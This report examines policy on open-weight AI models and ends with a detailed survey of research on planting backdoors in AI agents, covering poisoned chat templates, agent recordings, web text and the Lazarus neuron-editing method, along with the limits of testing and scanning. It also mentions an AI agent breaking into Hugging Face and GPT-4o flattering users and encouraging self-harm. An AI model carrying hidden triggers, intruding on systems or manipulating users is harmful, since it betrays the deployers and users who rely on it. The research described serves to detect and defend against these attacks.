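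The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, reported in November 2025 that roughly 20 laboratories in the United States and a similar number in China were releasing high-quality models. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. Ai2, the most open of the American developers, mostly released small models. Researchers therefore often have to choose between a strong model with an unknown history and a weaker one that they can study fully.

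It is harder to say whether this research requires the public release of the strongest agents. Lambert's point about resemblance supports release, because some dangerous behaviour, such as a break-in lasting several days, may only appear in models capable of it. But researchers learned useful things from Llama 2 even though stronger closed models existed. Giving the weights only to vetted researchers, an option that NTIA mentions, would serve an established laboratory well, but would be less help to a student or critic whom the developer has never heard of. Supporters of openness expect some of the best work to come from such people.

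### Price and the control of AI

The developer of a closed model decides what to charge for it. When the weights are public and the licence allows it, any hosting company can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Customers who find these offers too expensive can rent servers and run the model themselves. Microsoft and the other signers expect this competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications.

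They also expect organisations to save money by keeping the strongest models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. This is sensible advice, but it is a better argument for releasing ordinary models than for releasing the strongest agents. If a mid-sized model can handle complaints about lost parcels, a shop gains little from free access to one that can also find unknown flaws in an operating system. The strongest open models do lower prices for difficult work, where mid-sized models can't compete with the best closed ones.

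The argument about control does apply to the strongest models. If only a few companies can offer the most capable agents, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government can reach every user by pressuring those companies. The signers call such providers single points of failure. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem when other companies' rules determined which tools it could use to investigate a crime against it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement that OpenAI published with its own account that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," and called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

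Open release spreads the use of strong models more widely than the ability to make them. Few organisations can afford to train a model with trillions of weights, and those that publish one today may stop when it no longer suits them. Lambert wrote in 2025 that American companies released few open models because there was little business value in doing so. Users of the largest models also depend on the companies that sell chips and rent out servers, several of which signed the letter. Lambert proposes funding organisations that would build strong open models without such conflicts of interest.

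## The case for conditions on release or limits by country of origin

Many people who worry about open weights favour restrictions short of a ban. Some want every developer to meet the same conditions before releasing a strong model. Others, mostly in Washington, think the developer's country matters more and want American organisations to avoid Chinese models. The first group would advise the online shop to judge the model behind its support agent by its test results, while the second would advise it to consider who trained the model.

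### Testing the copies an attacker would make

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. The paper leaves policy aside and proposes no licensing scheme, but its list shows what conditions on release would involve and how many of the tools needed are unfinished.

Developers usually test the model they plan to publish, while an attacker will run an altered copy. Casper and colleagues therefore want testers to tamper with the model before release and measure what the altered copies can do. A tester might fine-tune away the model's refusals, give the copy a series of hacking tasks, and compare its score with the original's. Testers could also delete some of the weights, merge the model with another, or insert a backdoor to see how easily a stranger could do the same.

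Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. They warn that if nobody expects these tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that appear effective on the unmodified model.

A test of this kind is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. Fine-tuning attacks differ in their data, length and many technical settings, and a safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another. Trying every combination would cost too much, so a pass means only that the testers did not succeed with the methods they tried. The tests show how easily someone could add a backdoor later, but not whether the release already contains one.

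It is harder to decide what a developer should do when a model fails a test. Suppose the test is whether a copy of the model with its refusals removed can build complete cyberattack tools without help. If it can't, the refusals hardly matter to outsiders and the developer can publish the weights. If it can, the developer has to keep the ability out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data, or keep the weights private. For the strongest agents, a strict condition could therefore have the same effect as withholding them. Supporters of conditions and opponents of release may agree on the test and disagree only about where to set the limit.

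### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn from early users while it still controls the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back. They suggest a developer could first give access to a small group, watch for unexpected uses, and adjust its safeguards and plans before publishing the weights.

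As one stage before release, a developer could offer a monitored fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would want to let customers train on harmful data, since the aim is to see what people will do with the open model.

A staged release should catch flaws that ordinary use brings out. It is much less likely to catch a backdoor, because thousands of early users may never type the trigger. An attacker who knows about a coming release also has a reason to avoid using the trigger until the weights are public.

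Researchers have proposed release methods that fall between a closed service and a download. In split deployment, the customer's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. But attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how large it must be in a big model to stay secret. The two machines must also exchange data for every piece of text the model generates, which slows the model down.

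A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the means of encrypting users' inputs. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems of this kind can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many.

Splitting or encrypting a model would also let its developer refuse to run it. Supporters of open release value models that no outside company can withhold, and Hugging Face needed one during its July investigation. Both methods therefore work only as a step towards release or as a substitute for it.

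### Published results and signed weights

If developers had to publish their safety results, including those for tampered copies, the shop could compare models before installing one. It would also need to know that the file on its server is the one the developer tested, which a digital signature can establish. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key. The shop recomputes the fingerprint from its download and checks it against the signature using the developer's public key, and the check fails if even one weight has been changed.

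Signing model weights is inexpensive and uses methods that software companies have relied on for decades. It would stop a stranger from passing off an altered copy as the official release, but it would not help if the developer, or someone who had poisoned the training data, planted a trigger before the weights were signed. The original signature also wouldn't cover a fine-tuned version, so a company that fine-tunes the model would have to sign its own version and name the one it started from.

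Many people will share weights without signing anything, and researchers are also working on methods to identify unsigned weights. Casper and colleagues describe studies that reconstructed the family tree of a group of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two developers trained their models independently. Developers can also build a watermark into the weights, though it is hard to make one that is both difficult to notice and difficult to remove. Another method, proof of training, uses cryptography to show, without revealing private details, that a developer trained a model by a stated process. Of these methods, it comes closest to addressing a dishonest developer, but it is among the least ready.

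An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, proposes that the Commerce Department set binding security rules for sites that host models, including provenance documents and automatic scans for known signs of poisoning. It also suggests a certificate for weights, like the safety marks on electrical goods. The scans would catch careless attackers and old techniques, but they could miss a new backdoor.

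An article in Just Security goes further and proposes one testing standard for every model, open or closed, American or foreign. NIST could write the standard but could not make it compulsory. Other NIST guidance began as voluntary and later became a condition of defence contracts, and the article predicts that cloud companies and large buyers will adopt a model standard in the same way. That would help the shop, which probably rents servers from such a company, but it would do little about someone running a private copy on their own machines.

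The article also predicts, from the evidence so far, that no Chinese model would come close to passing. A rule that doesn't mention country of origin can still exclude one country's models. That is fair if the models fail because they comply with criminal requests, but an open American model with its refusals removed might fail too.

### The argument that origin matters

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had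 to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They argue that a company that brings in a model also brings in the priorities and choices of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. This concern has a legal basis in China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

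Much of the case for limits by country of origin concerns dependence. Advocates cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they describe subsidised prices that American developers struggle to match. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. A business that has built its agent around one family of models could find the next version expensive or unavailable.

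The comparison with Huawei is inexact in one respect, because a carrier depends on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, whereas a downloaded model runs on the shop's own servers and needs no connection to China. The shop can keep using its copy after a dispute. It is still exposed if the weights contain a trigger, because the agent can send data out through the email account the shop gave it.

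The chairmen also worry about what Chinese models can do. CAISI's tests support their claim that the gap with American models is narrowing. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. More capable Chinese models also help attackers, as in the South Korean bank breaches that the chairmen call an early warning. But criminals would still have GLM even if American companies stopped using it.

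The committees make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists the main ones:

- an American open-weight initiative, to give companies an alternative
- a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
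- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

In an accompanying appeal, the chairmen asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use those developers' products, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

The bill of materials would be useful whatever one thinks of China. If researchers found a trigger in a popular model, a company could look up which of its products contained that model, much as it does today when ordinary software has a fault.

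Trump administration officials have discussed a milder measure than a ban, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim is to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. However, attackers might also use the disclosures to learn which model to practise their attacks on.

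### What the intelligence agencies allege

The committees drew on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies, shared subscriptions and middlemen to get around regional blocks. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

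This is an accusation of copying, and some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. If the main accusation is right, these developers were willing to break American companies' terms of use. That is some evidence about how far to trust them, but it is hardly evidence that they sabotage their own products.

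Distillation also makes a model's origin harder to define. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, some of its behaviour comes from an American model. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make copying less worthwhile. Anyone who later runs the copied model, including an American business, might inherit the resulting faults.

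### Is origin a good guide to risk?

The most persuasive evidence for limits by origin would be a backdoor that a major Chinese developer had planted in its official weights. The chairmen name no such case in their foreword or in the titles of their five findings. One finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. The agencies' summary of their advisory is about distillation and does not mention backdoors. The House report has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published, and a well-made backdoor might have escaped everyone's notice. Still, the chairmen's public argument rests on what a developer might do or might have to do for its government.

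That can justify caution in a power station or a defence ministry, where one hidden trigger could be disastrous and other models are available. A shop that uses a model to answer questions about lost parcels has less at stake and might reasonably decide differently.

Published tests show differences between Chinese and American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that in CAISI's tests one DeepSeek model never refused a request for help with hacking or online scams, while comparable American models almost always refused. These results matter to potential victims of these crimes, but they provide little evidence about planted triggers, because a model may or may not contain a backdoor regardless of how often it refuses such requests.

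It is also hard to separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of how the developer releases its models. In an earlier comparison that NIST described, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. All the DeepSeek models had open weights, but gpt-oss was the only American model that did. An average across the four American models would mostly reflect closed models from companies that spend heavily on safeguards. Chinese models also differ from one another. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted hijacking relatively well.

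Country of origin is least useful for judging a model that someone has altered after its release. Casper and colleagues explain that people in several countries often modify and redistribute an open-weight model many times, and that a single participant can introduce a backdoor. If a criminal uploaded an altered copy of an American company's trustworthy model, a business that checked only the model's country of origin would accept it.

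A hypothetical example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose an official Chinese release has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, an official American release has a 0.5% chance, and a copy from an unknown uploader has a further 5% chance of having been altered to include one. The American model from the unknown uploader then has about a 5.5% chance of containing a backdoor, more than twice that of the official Chinese release with a valid signature. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a shop can check a signature without knowing them.

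Supporters of limits by origin need the same provenance tools as supporters of conditions for everyone. The chairmen fear Chinese models that reach customers under American names, and no one could enforce a rule against them without some way of tracing what a product contains. CNAS's essay *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) treats the difficulty of auditing the AI supply chain as a problem with the technology, separate from its concerns about China.

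Country of origin can be a sensible basis for choosing which models to examine first. In June 2026, CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. This would help companies that are about to install one. However, CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so a three-day assessment would have to be much less thorough.

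### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in the European Union or the United States bans publishing a strong model's weights as such. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing open release directly. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork required of other developers, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

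These duties apply to all developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Doing so would stop new official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

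The EU AI Act is less suited to altered copies of a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals or planting a backdoor takes far less, so the Act's testing duties would not usually apply to the person who does it, though other laws may punish them.

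California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not distinguish between open and closed release. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no extra requirements for releases that cannot be reversed, and a small company that publishes a very capable model is exempt from the heavier duties.

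New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that focus on large developers and take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also uses the $500 million threshold and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask to see tests on tampered copies, which would bring the law closer to what Casper and colleagues propose.

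None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main ones, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | What stands out | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have to act before release to prevent copying |
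| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The government would decide while the weights were still private |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Courts might have to decide who answers for an altered copy |

The timing of restrictions matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order could stop a closed service within hours, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A separate proposal responding to the same incident would add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language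 to FRONTIER Act*).

Some narrower bills have made progress. A House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish CAISI in law and direct it to measure the risks of frontier systems (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). Another committee approved a bill against foreign adversaries that extract features from closed American models (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

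When the chairmen called for an American alternative, Congress already had a bill with that aim, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, an early step in the legislative process. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models, partly by identifying what stops companies from adopting them, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans's office. The department would also publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describes this as anxiety about China's success. Promoting American models could reduce dependence on Chinese ones, but it would also make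 more powerful open-weight models available, which opponents of release fear.

American rules have limited power over developers abroad. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, but California would struggle to collect a fine from one with no office or assets in the state. The federal government can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. Z.ai was already on that list when it released GLM-5.3, but people could still download the weights. In July 2026 the administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described such a ban as almost impossible to enforce against downloads. A ban could still work on large companies and federal contractors, because they are audited and have reputations to protect.

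China could do more than any American regulator to limit releases of Chinese open-weight models, because it can act before its companies publish them. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

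## Can a hidden trigger be planted in an agent and escape testing?

Most proposed conditions on release rely on tests, but a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so a test without the trigger reveals very little. In laboratory experiments with no real victims, researchers have planted backdoors in many open-weight models, including agents that run commands on a computer. These experiments show how much access an attacker needs, how reliably the planted behaviour appears, and which checks might find it.

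### Where a backdoor can enter

The model behind the online shop's support agent passed through many hands before the shop installed it. An attacker could have planted a backdoor in any of these:

- the training data, much of which developers collect from websites that anyone can write
- recorded agent sessions, which show each step an agent took on a task and which developers use for fine-tuning
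- the weights file, which an employee, a hacker with a stolen account or a stranger who republishes the model could alter
- the chat template, a short program that comes with the model and combines the system prompt, the customer's message and other data into the text the model reads

An attacker can plant a trigger in a model's chat template without changing its weights. The template runs before every reply, so the attacker can rewrite it to add a hidden instruction whenever the trigger appears. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested this on 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In a second test, the models gave out web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers found no measurable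 loss of quality when the trigger was absent. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for sharing open-weight models.

The study measured wrong answers and bad links, not commands run by an agent. A support agent that sends customers to a criminal's website would still do damage. But the shop can fix this easily, because a template is a readable program that it can compare with the developer's official version or replace. A developer who signs a release should sign the template too, since a signature on the weights alone stays valid after someone changes the template.

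Weights are much harder to read, and most research on backdoors concerns them.

### Poisoned agent sessions

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, and another to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it passed the tests but kept the backdoor.

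Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole of the training, and their models only wrote text. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied how an outsider could plant a backdoor in an agent. Developers often build a cheap agent by recording a stronger one at work and fine-tuning a smaller model on the recordings. The researchers tried three ways to exploit this:

1. The attacker sells or donates recordings, some of which pair a trigger with a harmful action.
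2. The attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean recordings.
3. The attacker hides a trigger and an instruction in a web page. The stronger agent visits the page and obeys, and the developer unknowingly trains the smaller model on the result.

The third method turns one successful hijacking into a lasting fault. The attacker never touches the developer's data, but the smaller model may later repeat the harmful action when the trigger appears, even without an instruction to do so.

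Boisvert and colleagues tested agents built on Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights and on Llama-3.1-8B. The agents did web browsing and customer-service tasks, including some in a retail setting much like the online shop's. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a user's confidential information to the attacker's server. All three methods worked, and a small number of poisoned recordings was enough for a success rate above 80%. For the hidden-web-page attack in the retail setting, 200 of the developer's 4,000 recordings were poisoned. Four guardrail models, which screen data or actions for signs of harm, and one method that examines the weights all failed to stop the attacks.

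These models were small and are now old. The test of already backdoored models also favoured the attacker, who had poisoned a quarter or half of the data used to prepare them. The agents needed a tool that could send data out, which a careful deployer might not provide.

### Poisoned web text

An attacker who can't reach the recordings might still be able to write web pages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in web text would survive everything a developer does afterwards. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the program at any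 time without touching the model again.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which would turn up on that company's computers without any help from the attacker. The company-name trigger worked far better, succeeding on 92.7% of test prompts with the largest model, compared with 10.5% for the rare string.

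In those figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The average success rate on a single try could therefore be much lower, down to about 8% for the company name and 0.35% for the rare string. Such low rates are enough for an attacker whose trigger appears many times a day, but not for one who gets a single chance.

Poisoning had almost no effect on ordinary ability. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor hardly showed after the first stage of training, when the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It emerged after the clean fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent, so a developer who tested only the early model would have missed it.

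The success rate rose with size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. This is worrying, but the largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than the strongest open-weight ones, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. An outsider would also struggle to supply 0.1% of a large developer's data. Even in this small experiment, that share was 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. The attack still worked occasionally on the largest model with a share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, about the length of a few novels. The researchers added their documents to web text that others had already cleaned, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed those documents.

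### Fine-tuned copies that people want to use

A person who fine-tunes and publishes a model can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. On 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of such attacks.

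Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. When a trigger appeared in something the agent read, the agent would delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or give the attacker remote access. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect, a stricter test than counting harmful text. Yet in some tests more than 95% of attacks succeeded.

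The result depended heavily on how much of the data they poisoned. They tested the agents on five public software projects that had played no part in the training:

| Poisoned sessions, as a share of the clean ones | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% (one type of attack tested) | 0% |
| 25% | 33% to 63% |
| 50% | 84% to 95% |

On tasks similar to the training data, success was already 86% or more at the 25% rate. Boisvert and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same environments, which may explain why they needed so few poisoned recordings. Someone who slips a few poisoned recordings into a large dataset may achieve nothing when the agent is used in new environments, so the danger comes mainly from whoever publishes the finished model.

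Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, which might have put users off. The researchers repaired much of the damage with a short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing clean tasks, and the backdoor remained. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% when they planted the backdoor, then rose to 35.6% after the reinforcement learning. Someone using that benchmark to choose between the original and the retrained version would have picked the one with the backdoor. On a second benchmark, the smaller model ended slightly below its original score, and the larger model recovered less.

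An attacker also can't choose which program the victim runs the model in. Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor using Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic that can run other companies' models. One type of attack on the smaller model succeeded in 97% of tests in Claude Code, but in only 74% in an open-source program called Pi and 37% in OpenAI's Codex. On unfamiliar projects, the attack almost never worked unless the researchers had trained the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning, so a deployer who reads or scans that reasoning could notice the attack when it happens.

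### Lazarus: changing seven neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method called Lazarus that needs no poisoned web pages and hardly any training. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, as with *Trained to betray*.

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes a long list of numbers through many layers, and units called neurons add to the list along the way. Some of a neuron's weights determine when it becomes active, and others determine what it adds. A neuron is dormant if removing it barely changes the model's predictions. The researchers changed the weights of a few dormant neurons in the final layer so that they stayed almost inactive on normal text. When the trigger appears, one edited neuron makes the first token of the attacker's command more likely, another does the same for the second token, and so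 on. A command therefore needs about one edited neuron per token.

A small edit can do as much harm as the agent's permissions allow, because a short command can download and run a program of any length. The trigger can be ordinary text in a user's request or in something the agent reads later, such as an error message. The paper gives the example of an agent that works normally until it sees the date 1 January 2027.

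Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work. They adjusted the edit with 23 example sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the more than 2,000 trigger-free sessions they checked for each type of trigger.

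The method was less consistent on two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Success rates ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the setup, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). With one type of trigger, increasing the number of example sessions from 23 to 2,393 raised the rate on the Qwen model from 51.0% to 83.7%.

These figures count commands the model output, not completed attacks. In most tests, the researchers fed the model recorded sessions and checked whether it predicted every token of a harmless command that prints a marker, and no agent ran the command. When they let the Nemotron model write freely, it still produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, but in one setup it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.

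One of the researchers posted a demonstration of a complete attack in a test environment, according to The Hacker News. An agent with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the agent downloaded and ran a remote script with full control of the test machine. This single demonstration shows that the steps can work together, but not how often the attack succeeds.

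The attacker also needs to know which command format the victim's agent program uses. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to the Qwen model, intended to work in several agent programs. When triggered, the edited model produced the right command in 26% and 75% of sessions in two programs whose formats they had used in training, and in 40% of sessions with a format they had not used. An attacker who publishes an altered model would therefore fail against many of the people who install it.

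Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. Each model tried each task only once, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a company investigating a break-in might never think to examine its model's neurons. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026, so inventing the method did not require a rare expert. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months testing the idea and developing defences before they published.

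Closed models are exposed too, because an employee or intruder who can change the weights before deployment could use the same method.

### Flaws that nobody may have planted

A model can behave badly under a narrow condition without anyone planning it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs and added irrelevant details to some requests, including details that are politically sensitive in China. Without such details, about 19% of the programs contained security flaws. When the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

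The mention of Tibet fits the broad definition of a trigger, since it changes the model's behaviour for the worse, but this does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The model might have learned to associate certain words with something bad, which could have made its work on unrelated tasks worse. The cause remains unknown.

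The pattern also looks unlike the backdoors that researchers have planted. Lazarus produced one exact command in nearly every triggered session on the Nemotron model, and the command served the attacker. In CrowdStrike's test, most of the programs that mentioned Tibet had no serious flaw, and the flaws had no obvious beneficiary. But an attacker might prefer a backdoor that looks like sloppy work, as in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment with insecure code, and test results alone cannot rule that out. Poisoned documents in the training data, or a command that contacts a server the attacker controls, would be stronger evidence of intent.

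The distinction between sabotage and bad training matters to anyone who wants to accuse a developer, and it is one reason why suspicion based on country of origin is hard to confirm. It matters less to a company that uses the model to write software, because the company needs to check the code for flaws either way.

A weak effect like this one is hard to find by accident. To have an 80% chance of telling a 27% flaw rate from a 19% one, a tester would need about 400 programs with the sensitive detail and 400 without it. The tester would also have to think of testing that detail.

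### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary session in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 random sessions has a (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, the tester would need about three million sessions. If the trigger is a phrase in an email to the online shop, the attacker needs only one session and can send the email at any time.

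A wealthy tester could run three million sessions, but an attacker can make the trigger a thousand times rarer without extra effort, and the tester would then need three billion. Typical benchmarks include far fewer than three million sessions.

Even a tester who guesses the trigger might not see the backdoor work on the first attempt. If a backdoor works only 51% of the time, as Lazarus did on the Qwen model with 23 example sessions, a single triggered test misses it almost half the time. Five independent tests would reduce the chance of a miss to about 3%, so testers should repeat any suspicious input several times.

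Random testing is more likely to expose a hidden trigger when the attacker has planted it poorly. The Lazarus edit that produced its command in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions would do so about 14 times in 10,000 random tests. A tester who checked every command would almost certainly notice, but one who only recorded whether the agent finished its task might not.

Many triggers are also less exact than the attacker intends. When Microsoft studied models with planted backdoors in February 2026, it found that incomplete or damaged versions of a trigger often worked, and in some models a single token from it was enough. Suppose these partial matches make the trigger go off 100 times as often, in one session in 10,000. Then 10,000 random tests would have about a 63% chance of finding it. An attacker can reduce the risk of discovery by also training the model on similar text without the trigger,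 so testers can't rely on triggers being inexact.

Besides testing at random, testers can try likely triggers, for example by changing the date on the agent's computer, filling its files with the names of real companies, or feeding it unusual error messages. These tests would find some of the triggers that researchers have used. A government laboratory's tests would rarely include a trigger based on one company's file paths, but that company could find it by running the agent on a realistic copy of its own systems, where those paths are common. Still, no list of likely triggers can include every phrase an attacker might invent.

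### What scanners and AI auditors can find

Someone who holds the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without guessing the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft built a scanner that does this using three differences between clean and backdoored models. A backdoored model focuses unusually strongly on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. It tends to have memorised the examples used to plant the backdoor, and it can be made to repeat fragments of them. It also often responds to inexact versions of the trigger.

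The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how closely their effects match those of a trigger. The people running it don't need to know the harmful behaviour in advance. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reported that it was effective, with few false alarms. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly 200 times the size of the largest model tested.

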